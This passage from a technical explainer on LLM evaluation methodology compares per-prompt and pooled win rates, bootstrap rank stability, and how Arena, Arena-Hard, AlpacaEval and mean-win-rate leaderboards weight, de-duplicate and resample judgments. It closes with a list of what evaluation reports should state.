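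With eight prompts, A's lead in per-prompt averages is just distinguishable from zero, but B's pooled lead is not, and intervals from so few prompts are unreliable. The evaluator could report that A wins on a typical prompt and that it is unclear which method wins on a typical judgment. With 80 prompts, the intervals for A's per-prompt lead and B's pooled lead both exclude zero, which is reasonable evidence that the ranking really does depend on the aggregation level.

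Testing whether the two leads differ cannot replace this, because the difference can be highly significant even when A is ahead at both levels, for example by 9 points per prompt and 4 points pooled. An observed reversal can also be noise. If A leads by 1 point per prompt and trails by 1 point pooled, and both leads have standard errors of 3 points, the reversal is almost no evidence that the true ranking depends on the aggregation level.

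When a reversal is real, neither ranking is an error, and the evaluator's estimand determines which one to use.

### Counting how often each method comes first

The bootstrap of whole prompts that gives a standard error can also show how stable each ranking is and how often the rules disagree:

1. Draw a resample of prompts, keeping every method's judgments on each one.
2. Compute each method's per-prompt average and pooled rate from the same draw.
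3. Record which method comes first under each rule.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times.
5. Report how often each method comes first under each rule, and how often the rules choose different methods.

Both rules have to use the same draw of prompts. Otherwise, they would sometimes disagree only because their prompts differed. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how rankings depend on who labels the data, pairs its resamples for the same reason when it compares rankings from two pools of annotators.

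For the running example, the results depend only on how many of the eight draws are popular prompts, so they can be calculated exactly:

| Popular prompts in the draw | Probability | First by per-prompt average | First by pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 36.7% | A | A |
| 2 to 5 | 62.9% | A | B |
| 6 to 8 | 0.4% | B | B |

A comes first by per-prompt average in 99.6% of resamples, but B comes first by pooled rate in only 63.3%. The two rules give different winners in 62.9% of resamples. They can therefore often give different winners even when one of the rankings is unstable, so the evaluator should report all three figures. With 80 prompts in the same mix, B comes first by pooled rate in about 96% of resamples, and A almost always comes first by per-prompt average.

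These percentages are not the probability that a method is better. If two methods are equally good, one of them will still rank first in more than 95% of resamples in about one evaluation in ten. A threshold of 97.5% corresponds more closely to the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. In the 80-prompt example, the percentage falls slightly short of that threshold but the interval just excluded zero, so the evidence is borderline.

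Rankings of many methods need more care because a tiny change in a score can move a method by a whole place. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) cites work by Mogstad and colleagues showing that bootstrap intervals for ranks can have lower coverage than intended. The paper instead computes an interval for the difference between every pair of methods, making the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to be right at once. A method's best possible rank is then one plus the number of methods that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of methods minus the number that are clearly worse.

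For example, if a method has nine rivals, of which one is clearly better and six are clearly worse, it ranks between second and fourth. An evaluator can compute this range once from differences in per-prompt averages and again from differences in pooled rates. If the range is second to fourth under both rules, a move from second to third when switching rules needs no explanation.

### Rankings by type of prompt

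Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied their method to a release of about 140,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They chose ten language models and used the ten tags that the data set attaches to prompts, such as "code" and "creativity". They modeled each language model's score as a baseline plus an adjustment for every tag on the prompt. They treated each turn of a conversation as an independent comparison and left out ties.

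The ranks of two models, xAI's Grok-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, varied widely. The table gives each predicted rank out of ten, with its 95% interval.

| Type of prompt | Grok-4 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|
| "Specificity" tag only | 1 (1 to 1) | 10 (6 to 10) |
| "Problem solving" tag only | 9 (6 to 10) | 2 (1 to 8) |
| "Math" tag only | 2 (1 to 7) | 1 (1 to 7) |
| Complex coding (six tags) | 10 (10 to 10) | 2 (1 to 3) |
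| Creative tasks (four tags) | 1 (1 to 1) | 9 (4 to 10) |

Most of the other intervals were wide. On problem-solving prompts, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked fourth with an interval from 1 to 8. Many apparent changes in rank between prompt types could therefore be noise, but the contrast between Grok-4 and Qwen-Max on coding and creative tasks is too large to be noise.

This shows that one model's lead over another can vary greatly between prompts, which is necessary for a reversal when the models share the same judgment counts. It doesn't show that the leads are correlated with those counts. The analysis weights every comparison equally and never averages within a prompt first. Its baseline ranking describes only prompts with no tags, so it isn't an overall average.

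In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same release with all 53 of its models. They sorted the prompts into 53 topics and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation ranged from 0.60, for data processing and analysis, to over 0.93. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

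Their study also suggests how much repeated prompts could matter. Among 135,634 judgments, they found 205 versions of a question about the number of r's in "strawberry" and over 1,000 simple greetings. Users chose a winner for 79% of the greetings, even though the answers were often nearly identical.

If greetings make up 0.7% of the judgments and A's lead over B is 20 points larger on greetings than elsewhere, removing them changes A's overall lead by about 0.15 points. Removing all duplicates could have a larger effect. If they account for 20% of prompts, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* found for an overlapping period, and A's lead is 10 points larger on the repeats, removing them changes its lead by 2 points. That is enough to reorder methods with similar scores, but not to explain a jump from 19th to first.

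Many repeats in Arena come from one user putting the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day. When this happens, a high count reflects one person's repeated use rather than broad demand. Arena says it de-duplicates greetings before ranking the models, but its analysis doesn't report how much this changes the ranks.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided the same data by language in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. Grok-4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these differences may be noise, because they ranked models within any group with at least 50 votes. With 52 models, 50 votes give each model about two comparisons on average. They also measured how well each group's ranking fitted the votes that produced it, which favours small groups.

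Like the work on topics, this supports specifying a mix of languages in the estimand. Splitting votes by language differs from averaging them by prompt, though, and English can still dominate a per-prompt average if most prompts are in English.

### Dropping a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (ICLR 2026), Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change the leading language model on leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry gives each language model a score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between the two scores.

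Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, the researchers estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the order.

| Data | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
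|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, that version moved ahead of another version of GPT-4 into first place.

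This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Changing the aggregation rule can also easily reorder models this close, because moving from pooled to per-prompt weights usually alters the influence of far more than two votes. However, Huang and colleagues kept the weighting rule fixed and did not group votes by prompt, so their result is not direct evidence about aggregation level.

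They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But its human votes come from only 80 questions, with an average of about 42 votes each. Removing votes one at a time can therefore make the ranking look more secure than it would be with a different set of questions.

For win rates, removing whole prompts is more informative than removing individual judgments. Reversing B's pooled lead in the running example requires removing eight of the 260 judgments on the two methods, but only one of the eight prompts. Without prompt 7, A leads by 44/80 to 43/80. A's lead in per-prompt averages is much harder to reverse. Removing five of the six ordinary prompts produces a tie, and B moves ahead only when all six are removed.

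### Direct comparisons of the two levels

No published study appears to rank alignment methods by both per-prompt average and pooled win rate on the same judgments. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks in other fields, which group results by category, task or document instead of by prompt.

| Benchmark | What it compares | Groups | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteBench | 12 models predicting people's sensory judgments of food | 24 product categories | Same leader; rank correlation 0.881 |
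| GENEB | 40 genomic models | 13 categories with 100 tasks in total | Rank correlation 0.988 |
| TaxoBench | 7 research agents searching for papers | Surveys with different numbers of papers | Same order |

*TasteBench* (2026) is the most similar to a preference evaluation because it scores models on 935 pairs of products. Its categories contain 5 to 18 products, and larger categories supply more pairs. Weighting the categories equally lowered the models' scores by up to 5.5 points. *GENEB* (2026) found an average change of only 0.009 in its score, which has a maximum of 1. In *TaxoBench* (2026), weighting surveys equally raised the share of relevant papers that agents found by 0.5 to 1.7 points but did not change their ranking.

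Rank correlations can be high even when there are considerable changes in rank. The correlation formula implies a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 1.7 places in TasteBench and 1.8 in GENEB. Changes of that size matter little to someone choosing among the top ten models, but they can easily determine which of two similar methods ranks first in a paper.

Rankings can also stay the same when verdicts on single items change. In *Whose Gold?*, switching annotator pools reversed the verdict on 29.8% of items without changing the order of the models on the leaderboard. When there are only a few models and they differ widely in quality, almost any reasonable rule will rank them the same way.

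The choice of average can also change the order. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) examines two formulas for scoring classifiers, both called macro F1. One computes F1 for each class and averages the results, while the other averages precision and recall over classes and then computes F1 from those averages. The two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formulas can rank classifiers differently.

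Cohere reports that model rankings did not change when it used its annotators' full five-point scale instead of plain wins and losses. This does not test the aggregation level, because it changed the score for each judgment but not the weight of each prompt. Testing the aggregation level on alignment methods would require the judgment counts and win rates of both methods on every prompt, with counts that vary enough for the two summaries to differ.

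## Reading what published benchmarks average over

A leaderboard column headed "win rate" can hold a per-prompt average, a pooled rate or the output of a statistical model. A reader usually has to check the methods section or the code to find out which, looking for the unit the evaluators counted, the denominator, how they treated ties and repeated prompts, and the unit they resampled to get the uncertainty interval.

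The denominator of a published win rate often shows what the benchmark averages over. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's win ratio as its wins over all prompts and opponents, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. If 20 systems answer 500 prompts and a judge compares every pair once on each prompt, each system has 500 × 19, or 9,500, comparisons. This is a pooled rate, but because every prompt supplies 19 comparisons, it is also a per-prompt average. It also averages over opponents, so adding a weak system to the list will usually raise every other system's score.

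Other benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent. *Arena-Lite* (2024) describes two of the best known, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in these terms.

### Arena-Hard's weighted wins

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built the original Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics, discarded prompts and topics that scored poorly on qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. A plain average over those 500 prompts therefore weights the 250 topics equally, however popular each was with users. The 500 prompts that Yorke used from version 2.0 consist of 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, so a plain average over them weights the two subjects almost equally.

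Arena-Hard has each pair of answers judged in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 judgments. It counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one, and a tie as half a win. According to Arena, the organisation behind the benchmark, the judge's five labels penalise big losses more than small ones, which helps to separate models.

The extra wins also increase the denominator, so how much each prompt counts depends on its verdicts. A prompt's effective count is 2 if both preferences are slight, 4 if one is strong, and 6 if both are strong.

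Suppose a model receives one verdict on each of ten prompts, with three strong wins and seven slight losses. Its score depends on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt is a win or a loss | 3/10 | 30% |
| Five labels equally spaced from 0 to 1 | (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.25)/10 | 47.5% |
| Strong preferences count three times | (3 × 3)/(3 × 3 + 7 × 1) | 56% |

The covariance identity explains the gap between the first and last rows. The effective counts average 1.6 and their covariance with the outcomes is 0.42, so the gap is 0.42/1.6, or about 26 points. If the model's losses were strong as often as its wins, the gap would be zero.

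Equal spacing also makes strong preferences matter more, which an evaluator may well want, and it keeps every prompt's weight fixed. With triple counting, the verdicts on a model's answers set its prompt weights, so two models that face the same opponent on the same 500 prompts can end up with different weights. The weights also depend on the judge. Arena found that Claude 3 Opus called one answer "significantly better" far less often than GPT-4 Turbo did, so the same answers could have quite different effective counts under the two judges.

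Gao and colleagues found that five-point comparisons almost always reproduced Chatbot Arena's ranking less well than plain win-or-lose verdicts. This is a reason to doubt the value of the extra labels, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of triple counting.

### One run of Arena-Hard

Yorke tested how much the scoring rule and the judge's own inconsistency matter in practice. The study held two models' answers fixed, with GPT-4.1 mini as the candidate, and varied the instructions to the judge. Its main analysis used equal spacing, and repeating the comparisons with Arena-Hard's triple counting gave the same conclusions. That is reassuring for this pair of models, which Yorke chose because their published comparison was close to 50%, but it is weaker evidence about a model that wins narrowly and loses badly.

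Rerunning the default setup unchanged moved the overall score by about one point but changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards the candidate and 49 towards its opponent.

A one-point difference can still change a model's rank. Yorke scored three identical runs of GPT-4.1 mini by Arena-Hard's method, alongside the benchmark's published judgments of 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Several neighbouring models scored within about two points of it. A published rank from a single run can therefore differ by several places from the rank the same evaluators would get if they repeated the run.

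The judge's instructions can also change the number of ties. When the judge had to give only a label, without reasoning first, the share of tied prompts rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. An evaluator who drops ties would then average over 56.5% of the prompts instead of 81.5%, even though the benchmark and the answers were the same.

"Share of prompts won" is another figure. Yorke counts a prompt as a win if the average of its two verdicts favours the candidate even slightly. If every prompt had one tie and one slight win, the candidate would win 100% of prompts, but its win rate would be 75% if ties count as half a win, or 62.5% if the verdict levels are equally spaced.

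The confidence interval also depends on which unit is resampled. Yorke resamples whole prompts, keeping each prompt's judgments together. Li and colleagues resample comparisons, which treats the two judgments on a prompt as independent. With two judgments per prompt, the design effect is 1 + ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, the true standard error is about 22% larger than the one from resampling comparisons. Treating the three copies of a strong win as separate comparisons would understate the standard error further. In the ten-prompt example, 16 independent wins and losses would give a standard error of 12.4 points, while working from the ten prompts gives 17.9.

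### Bradley–Terry ratings

Arena, the site that began as Chatbot Arena, has no fixed opponent. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, it turns visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a positive strength $\lambda_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed votes most likely. Ratings are more useful than raw win rates on a site like this because they account for the strength of each model's opponents.

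With only two models, the fit reproduces the pooled rate. Suppose A wins $W$ of $M$ votes, and write $P$ for its fitted chance of winning. The logarithm of the likelihood is

$$W\ln P+(M-W)\ln(1-P)$$

This is largest where its slope is zero, so $W/P=(M-W)/(1-P)$, which gives $P=W/M$. Counting ties as half a win for each side doesn't change the result.

In the running example, the fit gives A a 49.2% chance (64/130) of beating the reference model. On a chess-style scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, A is 5 points behind. The per-prompt average of 70% would put it 147 points ahead. An analyst can get the 147-point lead from the same software by weighting each vote by $1/m_i$.

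With many models, the fit no longer reproduces the win rate for every pair, but it makes each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total, so the vote is still the unit of aggregation.

Arena-Hard also fits a Bradley–Terry model, then converts the fitted strengths back into win rates against the fixed opponent. Since every comparison includes that opponent, each model's fitted win rate depends only on its own verdicts and equals its weighted share of wins. With style control, the win rate also depends on other models' verdicts, because Arena-Hard uses all the models together to estimate the adjustment for features such as length and formatting.

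Yorke's figures suggest how much such choices can matter. With equal spacing and no style control, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 52.8% and 54.2% in the three October runs of the default setup. With triple counting and style control, a run from May gave 48.0%, close to the 48.6% that Arena-Hard published. The adjustment, the weighting and the date all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. But a reader who saw only one of the figures could easily misjudge the other.

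Gao and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry and the win ratio mostly ranked systems in the same order when verdicts were plain wins and losses. Both methods count comparisons, so their agreement is not evidence that averaging by prompt would give the same order.

### What reweighting corrects

Some models take part in far more votes than others, partly because new models start with none and retired ones stop receiving them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 the site adopted an improved scheme that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear.

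Reweighting matters because the Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation. If it described every pair of models exactly, unequal numbers of votes would affect only the precision of the ratings. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A and C are evenly matched. No set of strengths can fit all three results. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted chance that A beats B is 53.3%. If A against C gets ten times as many votes as each of the other pairs, that chance falls to 50.5%, because the extra weight on their even result pulls the fitted strengths of A and C closer together. Giving the three pairs equal total weight restores 53.3%.

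This makes votes on rare pairs count for more, so Arena reports wider intervals and therefore more ties in the ranking.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April 2026, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. This reweighting corrects for how often models are compared, but not for which prompts they are compared on. Within a pair of models, every vote has the same weight, so fifty votes on one question count fifty times as much as one vote on another. This kind of reweighting would change nothing in the running example, because it has only two models.

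Reweighting also can't correct for a changing mix of prompts. In the simulation from *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentioned earlier, four models compete while users gradually shift from one type of task, where B beats D 90% of the time, to another, where B beats D 20% of the time. Retiring D halfway through produced a completely different ranking from keeping it in. The simulation is older than the current reweighting, but reweighting would not remove the cause. If D retires when 90% of prompts are of the first type, B's win rate against it stays at 83% however the pair is weighted, although it would be 55% on an even mix.

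Arena's own mix changed again in May 2026, when it began to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that the site had converted into battles. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The site discards the battle if the user skips the vote, so none of these votes are ties, whereas users in standard battles can declare a tie. As these votes accumulate, the share of ties on the leaderboard will tend to fall even if the models stay the same. Arena adds terms to the fit to correct two biases it found in the new votes, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat.

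### Which votes the interval groups together

Until July 2025, Arena computed its intervals by resampling the data. It now uses a closed-form equation, which gave nearly the same intervals in its tests with a fraction of the computation. Arena, then called LMArena, released the code as a package named Arena-Rank. The package's introductory example loads columns for the first model, the second model and the winner. These columns don't identify the prompt, so the calculation has to treat two votes on the same prompt as independent.

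This probably matters less for Arena than for the running example. Most prompts on the site are new, and a repeated prompt usually gets new answers from a different pair of models, so the votes on it have less in common than fifty judgments of the same two answers. The understatement could be larger in small categories where many of the votes come from a few popular prompts.

Arena also publishes a rank spread, which it defines in its announcement of the method as the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given all the models' intervals. Any error in the intervals carries over into the spread.

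In other benchmarks, the natural unit may be larger than a prompt. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard where one conversation can contain several comparisons, and the winning answer becomes part of the context for the next comparison. These comparisons share a user and a subject, so an analyst should resample whole conversations.

The unit can also change while a leaderboard keeps its name. When Arena launched its video leaderboards in August 2025, several people could vote on the same pair of videos. Since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

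### Repeated prompts on Arena

Estimates of duplication depend on what counts as a repeat. The figures given earlier were about a fifth of prompts in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and a quarter in Arena's study. Arena used a loose similarity test, with a threshold its staff chose by reading pairs of prompts. Versions of "hi" alone made up 2.1% of Arena's data.

In 2024, Arena capped repeated prompts at 25 occurrences each, which LMSYS reported had removed about 8.6% of votes. Since 14 July 2025, Arena has instead kept a limited number of samples of each prompt in the most frequent 0.5% of unique prompts and discarded the extra copies. This removes around 10% of votes. Arena extended de-duplication to its text-to-image and video leaderboards in January 2026, and the changelog lists no further change to the rule up to 26 October 2026.

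The result is a pooled rate with a cap on the most frequent prompts. Prompts outside the top 0.5% keep all their votes, so a question asked a handful of times still counts that many times. The changelog doesn't specify how many samples of a high-frequency prompt are kept, so readers can't reproduce the weights from it. Arena also matches prompts by a hash, a short code computed from the text, so the cap normally misses rephrased versions of a question.

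A de-duplication rule that removes a tenth of the votes can shift a close comparison. If A wins 40% of the discarded votes and 52% of the rest, its pooled win rate is 50.8% before de-duplication and 52% after.

### AlpacaEval's prompt set

AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed opponent and produces one binary verdict per prompt, so the per-prompt average and the pooled rate are the same. The remaining choice is which prompts to include. The benchmark's designers made that choice when they assembled the list, and each type of task counts in proportion to its number of prompts.

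The choice of prompts affects the ranking. When Gao and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's prompts with Arena-Hard's in controlled comparisons, the resulting rankings always agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. This may partly reflect a shared population of users, since Arena-Hard's prompts came from Chatbot Arena. The closer agreement doesn't show that these prompts better represent what people ask for elsewhere.

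In 2024, Li and colleagues listed AlpacaEval 2.0 as a static set of 800 prompts, whereas they expected to update Arena-Hard frequently. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2025), the benchmark's data page, dates the latest update to 1 May 2025. Readers should therefore check which version of either benchmark each paper used before comparing scores. Many papers also report AlpacaEval's length-controlled score, which adjusts for answer length and so is not a plain share of wins.

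### Mean win rate over datasets

Some leaderboards use "win rate" for something that involves no preferences between answers. A model "wins" against another on a dataset if it has the higher score there, for example the higher accuracy. Its mean win rate is the share of other models that it beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{number of models beaten on dataset } k}{\text{number of other models}}$$

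where $K$ is the number of datasets. A dataset of 100 questions has the same weight as one of 1,000, and a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of fifty points.

Suppose model A scores 71, 71 and 40 on three datasets, and model B scores 70, 70 and 90. A's mean win rate is 67% and B's is 33%, although B has the higher average score, 76.7 against 60.7. If two weaker models are added, one scoring 60 on every dataset and the other 50, A stays at 67% but B rises to 78% and takes the lead, even though neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

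*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes mean win rate as widely used in benchmarking. It shows that, when no scores are tied, mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count would if each dataset were a voter. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each candidate points for its place on every ballot.

Ignoring margins has an advantage when developers might train on test data. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the overall ranking, assuming the model then placed first on each of those datasets. For 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the median was 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the plain average of scores. For 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the median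 was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the plain average. Mean win rate limits what any one dataset can contribute, whereas under a plain average a very large gain on a few datasets can make up for poor results on the rest.

That is a good reason to use it on a leaderboard that people may try to game. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how often users will prefer a model's answers, and its values can't be compared with those of a preference benchmark.

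### What a report should state

Per-prompt scores may not be enough to reproduce a benchmark's own weighting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* gives the benchmark's results as a grid of 500 prompts by 72 models, with scores from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. Readers can average each model's scores to get a per-prompt average that treats the verdict levels as equally spaced. But they can't recompute Arena-Hard's weighted count from the grid, because a score of 0.5 could come from two ties, with an effective count of 2, or from a strong win and a strong loss, with an effective count of 6.

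The safest format is a file with one row for each judgment, containing:

- an identifier for the prompt, and one for the conversation if it includes several comparisons
- the two methods or models, and which answer the judge saw first
- an identifier for each answer, if a model answered the same prompt more than once
- the original verdict, including its strength, ties, "both are bad" and unreadable outputs
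- an anonymous identifier for the rater, or the name and version of the model judge
- the prompt's category and the date, if the mix of prompts changed during collection.

The report itself should then state the choices that turn those rows into a result:

- the estimand, and the population of prompts or requests it describes
- the number of prompts and judgments, with the smallest, median and largest judgment count
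- the score for each kind of verdict, and whether a strong preference also adds to the denominator
- the rule for deciding that two prompts are the same, and any cap on repeats
- the rule for collecting extra judgments, and the number of prompts dropped for missing verdicts
- any weights, and any adjustment for style or length
- the unit resampled for the interval, or the unit on which a formula clusters
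- the per-prompt average and the pooled rate, with the main result marked.

If the prompts are private, a developer can replace their text with arbitrary identifiers. When every judgment scores 1, 0 or one half and has equal weight, readers can recompute both summaries from a table of each method's wins and judgment count on every prompt. For method A in the running example, that table has eight rows.
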